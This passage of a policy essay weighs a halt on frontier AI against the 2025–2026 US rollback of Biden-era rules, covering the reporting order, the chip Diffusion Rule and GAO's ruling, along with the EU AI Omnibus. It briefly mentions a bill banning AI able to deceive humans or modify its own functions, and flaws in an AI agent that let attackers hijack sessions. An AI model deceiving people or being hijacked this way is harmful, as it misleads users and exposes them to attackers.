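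Thresholds could also mislead people. Scher and colleagues warn of the "massive negative effect" of setting a training limit too high, but they are discussing the limits in their own draft treaty, so applying the warning to current laws is an inference. A developer whose model falls just below a legal threshold can treat that as an official finding that the model is harmless. Treaty negotiators might also start from the familiar numbers, even though the EU and US thresholds are far higher than the draft treaty's.

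One reply is that defeating a weak law seldom produces a strong one. LawAI argued to critics of SB 1047 and the RAISE Act that if such bills fail, the likely result is a worse law or none. Those critics feared too much regulation, but the point applies equally to people who want more. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, a post by an advocate of a global ban, concedes that weak rules do little about misalignment directly, but argues that they can make an early warning more visible and so help trigger a pause.

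Disclosure laws have also led to stronger rules in other fields. The US Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned adulterated and falsely labelled drugs and made manufacturers name certain dangerous ingredients, such as morphine and alcohol, on the label. It didn't require drugs to be approved before sale. In 1937 a company sold an untested medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. Federal officials could seize it only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. The next year, Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. The 1906 law had given the government inspectors and some legal authority to build on, but the stronger law came 32 years later and only after a disaster, which is what a halt is meant to prevent.

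Regulation can also stop at disclosure. The Securities Act of 1933 requires American companies to disclose their finances before they sell shares to the public. Federal regulators can block a sale if the disclosures are misleading, but they still can't block one because the investment is bad. Some states let officials refuse unfair offerings, but in 1996 Congress took that power away for shares listed on the main national exchanges.

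So far, American AI law has resembled securities law, which relies on disclosure, more than drug law, which requires approval before sale. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that several state bills moved away from liability and towards transparency, partly in response to the fight over SB 1047. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a consensus is emerging around safety frameworks that companies implement and publish. Illinois goes somewhat further with outside audits. *What are the theories of change behind SB53 and the RAISE act?* argues that neither law will do much on its own and asks their supporters what the next steps are, which seems the right question.

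### What the sceptics would build

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the most impatient position. It advises against smaller steps that merely keep open the option of a later shutdown, and argues that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer before it is too late. MIRI's governance team nevertheless works on such steps in case governments prefer them.

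The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar, would permanently outlaw systems that exceed human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). It would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Development of other advanced AI would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had made safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment.

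The bill would supply the missing power to forbid superintelligence. But it would also license the development of less advanced systems, so the new department would have to judge which advanced systems are safe, a problem that Scher and colleagues raise. The ban on deception might also cover models already on sale, depending on how the department applied it. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but Fortune's *"It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'"* (2026) says it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

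Casar acknowledged that some people object to a domestic pause without an international agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They want a treaty of unlimited duration that nobody can weaken unless every member of its executive council agrees. The council would start with the United States and China, so a new American president could not loosen the limits alone. Either country could still withdraw.

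ControlAI also wants an international agreement, but distinguishes superintelligence from the things needed to build it, such as computing power. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* (2026), Leahy and Alfour support unilateral bans on superintelligence. They would restrict computing power only through agreements that take effect once enough countries have joined, because a country that gave it up alone would lose economic and military strength.

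They therefore oppose stopping construction of American data centres, which Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Leahy and Alfour argue that companies could build abroad or get more from the data centres they have. They cite an estimate that training a model equivalent to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, now costs about $73, down from perhaps $43,000.

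Under the MIRI governance team's plan, the coalition that signs the treaty would control chips. MIRI notes that American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. If the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies, outsiders would find it virtually impossible to make the most advanced AI hardware. This part of the plan borrows most from existing law, since the coalition would use export controls to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from countries that refused to join. Those countries would lose computing power over time as their chips wore out and became obsolete, though better training methods could offset some of the loss.

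## The case that the rules deserved to be rolled back

Most people who want a halt would like stronger AI rules, though they disagree about how useful the early ones were. Supporters of the rollback think governments made the rules too early or should not have made them at all. In the United States, they mostly object to regulating AI developers. In the EU, the officials who proposed delaying parts of the AI Act said that they still wanted the rules but that companies and governments were not ready to apply them.

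President Trump signed Executive Order 14179 on 23 January 2025, three days after taking office. The order revokes AI policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation" (Federal Register, 2025). Its stated aim is to sustain American "global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump also wrote that AI systems must be free from ideological bias. The White House accused the Biden order of "onerous and unnecessary government control" in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025).

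Neither document names a company that the Biden order had slowed, or discusses whether very capable models could be dangerous. Commerce had never finalized its reporting rule, so companies had not yet faced most of the burden. The fuller arguments appear in later statements, many by David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and kept advising Trump afterwards.

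### Whether anyone knew what to regulate

In June 2026, Sacks complained that people were treating AI as an imminent catastrophe that required government intervention, with "very little evidence to support it", though he said he was open to evidence, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026). On this view, a law written early in a technology's development rests mostly on lawmakers' guesses, and companies bear the burden whether or not those guesses were right. Winter and Bullock, who take the risks of AI very seriously, oppose heavy regulation for now, for much the same reason.

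This is a good argument against a licence or a ban, but a much weaker one against a reporting duty, because reports can help a government find out which risks are real. In the same interview, Sacks described Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, as "at the level of a cyber weapon". The Biden order would have required developers of the largest models to report test results that might reveal such abilities.

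Critics also object to using compute as a measure of danger. When Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. The amount of computation used to train a model is only loosely related to what the model can do, because training methods keep getting more efficient and a developer can often improve a finished model's answers by running it for longer on each question. Under Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models, agencies will instead set the threshold with classified tests of a model's hacking abilities, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

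However, officials can test a model only once it exists, and a halt would have to prevent a training run before it starts. They can estimate the run's compute in advance from the size of the cluster and the planned schedule. Scher and colleagues propose lowering a compute limit over time to keep it useful.

### Fifty state laws and small companies

The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Trump issued in December, argues that state laws create "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that is especially hard on start-ups. It also says that some states regulate conduct outside their borders, and that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers. Trump asked Congress to replace such laws with a "minimally burdensome national standard".

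The worry about start-ups is reasonable, since a small company may need much the same legal advice as Google but have far less money to pay for it. But the frontier laws mostly avoid this problem. In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replies that many of the rules his company supports exempt developers with low revenue or low training costs, or cover only cutting-edge models. The worry fits Colorado's law better, because ordinary businesses use AI for decisions such as hiring.

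Sacks suspects Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning it wants rules so strict that only Anthropic can easily comply. Kahn answers that large restaurant chains also handle regulation more easily than small restaurants, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants. Rules for frontier developers could still favour incumbents over a start-up that grew large enough to lose its exemption.

The patchwork argument supports replacing state laws with a federal one. It gives much less support to removing them before Congress passes a replacement, particularly since the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois impose many of the same duties.

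### Chip quotas and the race with China

When the Commerce Department dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it said the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The rule spared Japan and South Korea but put new limits on Mexico and Portugal (Digital Watch, *US scraps Biden AI chip export rule*). Portugal, a founding member of NATO, had some reason to take offense. Countries that can't buy enough American chips also have a reason to buy Chinese ones.

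The Biden administration had called the rule "necessary to protect U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", according to Kharon. A buyer in a friendly country can resell chips to China or rent them to a Chinese company, and worldwide licensing was meant to make this harder. The Commerce Department evidently still saw chip diversion as a problem, because it also issued guidance that day on preventing it. A halt would similarly require knowing where chips are, but it wouldn't require ranking allies. MIRI's draft treaty would set the same limits for every member.

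The argument about China is broader. Sacks told Fox Business that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts". He told Hugh Hewitt in an interview that a lead can become permanent as developers build their products on the winner's platform. A 90-day government review would use up between a third and a half of the lead Sacks describes if it delayed all of a company's work, but the company could keep training its next model during a pre-release review. Kahn points out that China has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content, and that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material.

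The China argument is much stronger against a halt by the United States alone. Scher and colleagues roughly agree with Sacks about the size of the American lead, but they conclude that America should negotiate a treaty with China, while he concludes that it should keep going. His argument has little force against a halt that China joined and inspectors could verify, though someone who doubts that China would comply could still reasonably reject the treaty.

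In September 2026, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he opposed giving them an antitrust waiver or creating an approval process, arguing that product liability and market pressure already discipline them. But liability is a poor safeguard against extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. His position is also hard to reconcile with his argument about China, since a voluntary stop by the leading American companies would also let Chinese companies catch up.

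### Europe's unfinished standards

The European Commission's argument was more practical. The AI Act sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in recruitment or as a safety component of a machine. Most of these requirements were due to apply from August 2026 or August 2027. Companies were supposed to follow harmonised standards, which are technical documents explaining how to comply.

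Those standards were late. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) added that countries had been slow to appoint the authorities and certification bodies that would check compliance. Companies would have had to spend money without knowing exactly what to do or, in some countries, who would inspect them. The Commission therefore proposed starting the high-risk duties only when standards or other support were ready. It described its amendments as technical changes to "rules that were already agreed at political level", and estimated that they could save about €297 million to €433 million.

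The final AI Omnibus gives the same reasons. It also bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, according to the Official Journal of the European Union. The law firm Steptoe notes that the existing duties on general-purpose models stayed in force. The European case therefore gives little support to the view that frontier AI should be unregulated.

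One reply is that governments caused part of the delay. If late preparation justifies postponing a law, a government that dislikes the law can delay it by preparing slowly. Some of the proposal also had little to do with missing standards, such as the plan to end providers' duty to register certain systems they had judged not to be high-risk. The Commission did no impact assessment, saying there were no meaningful alternatives to compare.

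A halt based on compute would be easier to comply with, because a developer can count FLOP without waiting years for standards to be developed. But governments would still have to appoint and train inspectors before the limits took effect.

### The fear that voluntary review becomes licensing

In May 2026, the White House prepared an order inviting companies to submit their most capable models to the government up to 90 days before release. Trump postponed it about three hours before the signing ceremony, after a call from Sacks. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks reportedly warned that the voluntary system could "harden into a de facto licensing regime", slow American companies and help China. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) cites Politico's report that Sacks also feared a later administration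 would make the reviews mandatory. He worried about this even though the draft expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to Tech Policy Press.

These accounts of private conversations rely partly on unnamed officials, but Sacks later made a similar argument in public. Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) quotes him attacking a proposed "FINRA for AI", modelled on the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. He predicted that its voluntary standards would become law, and that regulators would then shut off open models because nobody can withdraw them after release.

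Under the May draft, agencies would have defined a "covered frontier model", the National Security Agency would have led work on classified tests, and officials would have helped choose which outside partners got early access. After a few years, the government would have had trained staff, working tests and companies used to waiting for the results. A later government could then have turned this system into licensing by removing the companies' right to refuse and giving officials the power to block a release.

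Sacks thus expects roughly what supporters of building on existing law hope for. Someone who thinks a halt would be a disaster has good reason to oppose even a cheap and harmless first step toward one, so pointing out that the step is harmless doesn't answer the objection.

Some proposals follow this path openly. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested an industry-funded testing body that would start as voluntary. Fortune (2026) reports that the government could later make its system mandatory for models distributed in the United States. Officials circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory body for frontier developers, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Frazier and Rozenshtein concede that a voluntary programme can become a template for a mandatory one, though they think the security benefits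 are worth the risk. The history of securities law shows that voluntary programmes don't inevitably become mandatory.

Their best reply is that blocking the formal process leaves an informal one in its place. By May, the White House had stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, a step Kahn calls "a kind of ad hoc licensing process". Frazier and Rozenshtein expect a serious AI-enabled cyberattack sooner or later, and think a government without an orderly process would respond with hasty and excessive rules. People who resist a limited review now because they fear licensing might therefore end up with a worse version of it.

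Trump signed a revised order in June with a 30-day window. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks had pushed for language against mandatory licensing. Under the resulting clause, nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing. Congress can still pass a licensing law, and a later president can revoke the whole order. Supporters of the rollback therefore have the same problem making their policy last as supporters of a halt.

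### What this view predicts once people accept a danger

The arguments for the rollback lead to different predictions about what governments would do if most officials came to accept that a particular AI danger was real:

| Reason for opposing the early rules | What should follow once officials accept the danger |
|---|---|
| The risks were unproven | Targeted rules return |
| Compute is a poor measure | Rules depend on tests of ability |
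| State laws conflict | Congress passes a single national law |
| Rules help China | Defences grow, with few limits on American companies |
| Standards were unfinished | The delayed duties take effect |

Sacks's statements support more than one of these predictions. He told Fox Business that "if there's actually a problem, we should do something about it", but in the same interview he opposed approval modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, even though he accepted that Mythos raised serious cybersecurity concerns. According to Tech Policy Press, he had argued earlier that Chinese and other models would have similar hacking abilities within six months, so the United States should strengthen its computer systems instead of constraining its companies.

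Other Republicans wanted to go further. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested drug-style licensing in May. In a poll of Republican voters reported by Kahn, 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published the poll, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

Even if the prediction most favourable to regulation comes true, that may not be enough for a halt. Officials can test whether a model is good at hacking and then restrict its release. But a government that waits for proof that a system could be catastrophic may get that proof only after a company has built such a system.

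## How rules made by the US executive were undone

How easily the Trump administration could remove the early AI rules depended mostly on how the Biden administration had made them. The two American measures most relevant to a halt were the 2023 executive order, which included a reporting duty, and the 2025 rule on worldwide chip exports. Trump ended the order with a signature on his first day in office. The Commerce Department suspended the export rule by press release, but the rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months.

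### An order that lasted 448 days

Executive Order 14110 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from AI developers under the Defense Production Act. Section 705 of that Act lets the government demand records and answers from companies. Commerce had long used it to survey industries that supply the military.

The reports covered training runs above 10^26 operations and the largest computing clusters. The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower, presumably because even a fairly small one might help someone design a pathogen.

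Commerce sent developers a first survey in early 2024. On 11 September it proposed regular reporting in a draft rule titled *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters*. Every quarter, a company would have told Commerce about any covered training run or cluster it planned for the next six months. Commerce would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. Without the six-month horizon, a company with a large cluster could have started and finished a run between two reports.

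By then the order was 317 days old and had 131 days left. Commerce accepted comments until 11 October but took the proposal no further, though it does not seem to have formally withdrawn it.

The revocation can't have surprised the department, because the Republican Party's July 2024 platform had promised it. Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, signed on 20 January 2025, revoked the Biden order on AI. It lists 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda for cancellation, and the AI order takes up a single line, with no specific reason given. Some sources attribute the revocation to Executive Order 14179, but that order describes the Biden order as already revoked and directs agencies to review what they had done under it.

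If Commerce had finished the reporting rule before the order was revoked, the rule might have stayed in force for a while, because its legal force would have come from the Defense Production Act. Commerce would have had to repeal it separately or stop enforcing it. Stopping enforcement takes very little effort, as Commerce later showed with the export rule.

### A statute that keeps expiring

The reporting duty also had a problem unrelated to Trump, because it relied on a power that could expire. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 with an expiry date, and the Act has needed regular renewal ever since. Congressional Research Service (2026) lists the few permanent parts, which include the review of foreign investments and a power to shield companies from antitrust law when they make voluntary agreements for national defence. The list does not include section 705, the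 power to demand information.

The Act expired on 30 September 2025, at the start of a government shutdown. In November Congress revived it until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), and in December extended it to 30 September 2026. The administration evidently considered the Act still in force in October 2026, when it announced plans to use it to raise fuel production, as CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reports. Congress may have extended the Act again through the stopgap funding law of early September, which prolonged some other expiring powers, according to *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026). If that law also covered the Defense Production Act, the Act is due to expire again on 11 December 2026.

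Even if Trump had kept Biden's order, the government would have lost the legal power to require its reports for about six weeks in autumn 2025, when the Defense Production Act lapsed. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals of the act since 1950 and at least two lapses in the past 40 years. An earlier lapse ran from October 1990 to August 1991, covering the whole Gulf War.

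That is a good record for a temporary law. A short lapse does little harm to a reporting duty, since companies can send their reports late. A lapse in a training ban would be more serious, because in six weeks a cluster of 100,000 H100s running at its theoretical top speed could complete three training runs of 10^26 operations each.

Opponents can also use each renewal to drop the parts they dislike without passing a repeal. In 1953 Congress renewed only three of the Act's seven titles. It let the other four expire, which had allowed the government to requisition property, control wages and prices, settle labour disputes and restrict consumer credit. A power to stop AI training would probably be as controversial as any of those powers.

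Rules can sometimes stay in force after the statute behind them expires, but only while the president wants them to continue. After the main export control statute expired in 2001, successive presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls running until Congress replaced the statute with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

### What outlived the order

The US AI Safety Institute survived because the Commerce Department had set it up under older authority. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI kept testing models, with an emphasis on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and foreign systems. It also took on guarding American companies against burdensome regulation by other governments, a job that fits poorly with any role it might have in a halt.

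Its testing agreements also survived. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release, and this work continued under the new name, CAISI. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined the flaws to take control of the user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

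Some other products of the order also remained in some form:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, kept its July 2024 guide to the risks of generative AI. Companies may ignore it.
- The White House budget office replaced Biden's rules on how agencies use AI in April 2025, but kept each agency's chief AI officer and extra safeguards for high-impact uses.
- Trump ordered a replacement for the 2024 framework on screening orders of synthetic DNA in May 2025.
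- The unfinished rule on foreign cloud customers lost part of its basis. The rest comes from an order that Trump himself signed in January 2021, and the revocation did not touch that.

The parts that lasted were voluntary or applied mainly to the government's own conduct and funding, and none of them requires an AI developer to tell the government anything. Supporters of building on existing law can still count the institute as a gain, since it kept experts in government and gave them practice on real models. But the companies could end the testing agreements, and an agency trying to halt their work could hardly rely on their consent.

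### How the chip quotas would have worked

The AI Diffusion Rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips with few limits. China, Russia, the other countries under an American arms embargo, and Macau remained barred from buying them. All other countries had a quota. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter that welcomed the repeal, puts the number of countries in this middle group at more than 120.

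The Bureau of Industry and Security measured chip imports by computing capacity instead of by number of chips. Its unit, total processing performance (TPP), is the trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 x 16, or 15,824. A country in the middle group could import up to 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, equivalent to about 49,900 H100s.

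Portugal was in this group. If three companies had each bought 15,000 H100s for Portuguese data centres, they would have used 712 million TPP of its quota, leaving room for about 4,900 more H100s. A fourth company that wanted 15,000 would have had to wait until 2028, unless the bureau had approved it as a trusted data-centre operator. Portugal could also have doubled its quota by signing a security agreement with the United States. The original quota would have covered fewer than 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, at about 36,000 TPP each.

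Measuring capacity would suit a halt, because the limit does not loosen as chips get faster. The exemption for small buyers would not suit one, because any single buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without counting against the country's quota. A cluster of that size could reach 10^24 FLOP, the ban threshold in MIRI's draft, in about a week at full speed.

The rule was the first to control closed model weights, and of all the American rules of January 2025 it came closest to treating a finished model as dangerous to pass on. It covered even some models that foreign companies trained abroad with American chips. When American cloud companies trained a covered model for a customer, they now had to treat the job as a warning sign and check whether the customer might send the weights somewhere that required a licence.

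### Suspension by press release

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule and until January 2026 for the rest, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Two days before the May deadline, Commerce announced on its website that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule.

Commerce published two versions of the announcement, and GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) points out that they differ on what the department had done. On the web page, Commerce said it had "announced" a rescission, while in the PDF it said it had "initiated" one. Neither version repealed the rule, which stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of agency rules. Commerce later confirmed that the rule would remain there until the department completed a formal repeal.

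Commerce also promised a replacement. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes the head of the export control bureau promising a "bold, inclusive strategy" to share American AI with trusted countries. The law firm thought the new restrictions might also serve as leverage in trade talks. The bureau sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

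The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could have acted faster, since the usual rulemaking steps do not apply to export controls, and it used ordinary legal documents for other rules in the same period. On 30 September 2025 it formally repealed a Biden-era rule on firearms exports (Thompson Hine, *BIS Rescinds Previous Firearms Interim Final Rule*, 2025). On the same day it published a rule extending export restrictions to companies owned by firms on its blacklists. It suspended that rule six weeks later, during a trade truce with China, through a published order with an end date (BIS, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2026). In January 2026 it issued a final rule that eased licence reviews for certain chips going to China (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

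Slow procedure therefore doesn't explain why the Diffusion Rule stayed on the books. More likely, officials wanted to publish the repeal and the replacement together but couldn't decide what the replacement should be.

### Why Congress's auditor called the press release a rule

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether Commerce had acted properly. The answer depended on the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of GAO before the rule takes effect. Congress then has a limited time to cancel the rule by a simplified procedure. If the press release counted as a rule, Commerce should have sent it to Congress before acting on it.

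GAO answered on 12 May 2026, in decision B-337935. Commerce had not yet taken any of the steps needed to carry out the planned repeal, so Congress had nothing to review. But Commerce's order not to enforce the rule was already in effect, and GAO examined it separately.

The Act borrows a broad definition of a rule from administrative law. A rule is an agency's statement about the future that carries out law or policy or describes the agency's procedures. The order easily met this definition. Commerce issued it, it applied to every exporter from then on, and it replaced what Commerce called the "ill-conceived" policy of the previous administration. GAO added that Commerce had used its own statutory authority and had not merely passed on a decision by the president. The law does not treat the president as an agency, so GAO would have had a harder case if Trump had suspended the rule himself,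 and Warren could not have used the same argument against the revocation of Biden's order.

Commerce replied that the announcement was not final, relying on *Soundboard Association v. FTC*, a 2018 court case about when a company may sue over an agency's action. GAO answered that the test for a private lawsuit does not determine when Congress may oversee an agency. It also found no process in which the order could have been an early step. In 2024, GAO had decided that draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology was not a rule because the institute had asked for comments and planned to revise the draft. Commerce, by contrast, had not asked for comments on the decision to stop enforcing.

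That left the Act's exceptions, two of which were easy to dismiss because the order was not aimed at one named company and was not an internal personnel matter. Most of the dispute was about the third, which exempts procedural rules that don't substantially affect outsiders. Commerce said it was only using the enforcement discretion that every agency has.

GAO tested this argument against earlier decisions. In 2024 it accepted a 12-month grace period for student loan repayments. Borrowers who missed a payment would not go into default, but they still owed the money and interest kept accruing, so their legal duty had not changed. In January 2026 it decided the other way about a press statement telling certain credit unions that they no longer had to report their income from overdraft fees, because that statement removed the duty itself.

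GAO thought the export case was like the second one, because companies no longer needed the new licences or had to follow the new controls on model weights. Commerce had also weakened its own argument by telling GAO that its decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which implied that it affected outsiders. GAO therefore concluded that the press release was a rule and that Commerce had to send it to Congress before it could take effect.

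The reasoning is persuasive, but it did not change enforcement. GAO cannot compel the bureau to enforce a rule (Holland & Knight, 2026). When the law firm Pillsbury wrote about the decision, Commerce had not sent the press release to Congress or said whether it would. Most courts read the Congressional Review Act as barring lawsuits over such failures. If Congress had voted to cancel the non-enforcement policy, Trump could have vetoed the resolution.

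### The confusion it caused

When Commerce stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, exporters could not easily tell whether an older licence requirement still applied, a problem Commerce probably had not intended. The requirement covered chip sales to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, even if the buyer itself was in another country. Its status was unclear because the Diffusion Rule had rewritten parts of the older chip controls, and the requirement's original wording was no longer in the code.

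Commerce issued guidance at the end of May 2026 saying that it did. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), Chinese-owned firms may have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence for 18 months, though Trump officials disputed that there had ever been a gap. Eighteen months looks too high, since the guidance came less than 13 months after the press release and less than 17 after the Diffusion Rule. Still, for about a year a careful lawyer could have been unsure whether one of the main American controls on China was in force.

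The suspension, announced in a press release, gave exporters much less protection than a repeal would have. Pillsbury advised them to keep checking their sales against the Diffusion Rule, because it was still legally in effect and the government has five years to bring a case. A company that shipped chips in June 2025 without a licence required by the rule could in theory face penalties until June 2030, during the next president's term. It could argue that it had relied on the government's own announcement, and a prosecutor might not want to test that argument.

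### The repeal of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the bureau repealed the Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect the same day and states that the rule "has never been enforced".

The repeal was a small part of a rule that mostly added controls. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also mentions worldwide attention to chips reaching China and predictions of close scrutiny by Congress. The bureau ran American export controls, but its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the rule was "written by and at the direction of"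 the Treasury and the National Security Council, apparently to make clear that the bureau had not written it.

The new rule removed the country quotas, the worldwide licence requirement, the exemption for small buyers and the scheme for trusted data centres. It also removed the control on model weights and, Gayed notes, even the definition of "model weights" from the code. According to Morrison Foerster, two parts of the Diffusion Rule survived, a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of controls on chips made abroad with American technology.

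The bureau replaced the quotas with the earlier licence requirements for groups of countries that include China. It extended those requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies in these five countries are exempt if the exporter files reports. Portugal, which the quotas would have limited to 49,900 chips, now needs no licence for an ordinary purchase.

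The bureau also restricted chip sales to data centres, wherever they are, that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the bureau had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export.

Gayed calls the change one of the largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy, which is fair as a comparison of two legal texts. In practice, though, controls had become tighter by November 2026, when the code loosened them on paper. Nobody had enforced the old rule, so its removal relieved exporters of no real burden, and the licence requirements for five countries and for data centres serving Chinese companies were new.

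### What the two cases mean for a halt

| | Executive Order 14110 | AI Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Statute behind it | Defense Production Act, which expires unless renewed | Export Control Reform Act, which has no expiry date |
| Stopped working | 20 January 2025 | 13 May 2025, before most duties applied |
| Ended in law | 20 January 2025 | 19 November 2026 |
| Days in force on paper | 448 | 675 |
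| How it ended | Signature | Press release, then repeal |

The rule requiring worldwide chip licensing and controlling model weights never operated, but it stayed on the books about 50% longer than the order did. Time on the books is therefore a poor measure of durability, since a survey of American law in the summer of 2026 would have listed both controls among the rules that had lasted. To check American compliance with a treaty, Chinese officials would have needed to see licences, refusals and penalties, because the Code of Federal Regulations did not show what American companies were allowed to do.

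These cases help sceptics of existing law most. Regular advance notice of training runs, a count of exported chips and a control on model weights would all have helped a halt, but none of them ever operated. No vote was needed to undo them, and GAO's objection came 364 days after the press release. If Commerce had suspended a ban on training in the same way, a company could have built the forbidden model long before GAO objected.

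Putting such a ban in a statute would give it only limited protection. In 2024 Congress passed a law to ban the video app TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Days later Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it. He extended the order repeatedly while a sale was under negotiation, and the app stayed available for a year. A president who didn't want to stop AI development might likewise decline to enforce a halt, even though repealing it would require Congress.

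Supporters of building on existing law can reasonably reply, though their case is weaker, that the statutes, the licensing office and the testing institute outlasted the rules. In November 2026 the bureau used the same 2018 statute to impose a new worldwide control that applied on the day of publication. A future president could probably restart AI reporting about as fast, since Biden's Commerce Department took only about three months to send its first survey and the draft of a permanent rule already exists. On this evidence, supporters should focus on legal powers and staff and expect any single rule to be temporary. That would be enough to prepare for a halt, but not for the halt itself.

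Supporters of the rollback can say that rules made without Congress deserved no more protection than they got. The Biden administration rushed out the Diffusion Rule in its last week, so it had little ground to complain when its successors dropped the rule just as abruptly. But the suspension was no more secure, because until November 2026 new leadership at Commerce could have restored the quotas by telling staff to start enforcing them. The replacement rule is also an interim final rule, made without a vote in Congress or prior comments, and a later administration could suspend it with a press release.

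## How far the EU AI Act was weakened

The AI Omnibus delayed the AI Act's rules for AI in areas such as hiring and machinery, but left the duties on frontier models almost unchanged. The European Commission needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council to drop or postpone any part of the Act, whereas the Commerce Department had dropped its chip quotas with a press release. Getting that agreement took 250 days, and the Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties it postponed would have applied.

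### From proposal to law

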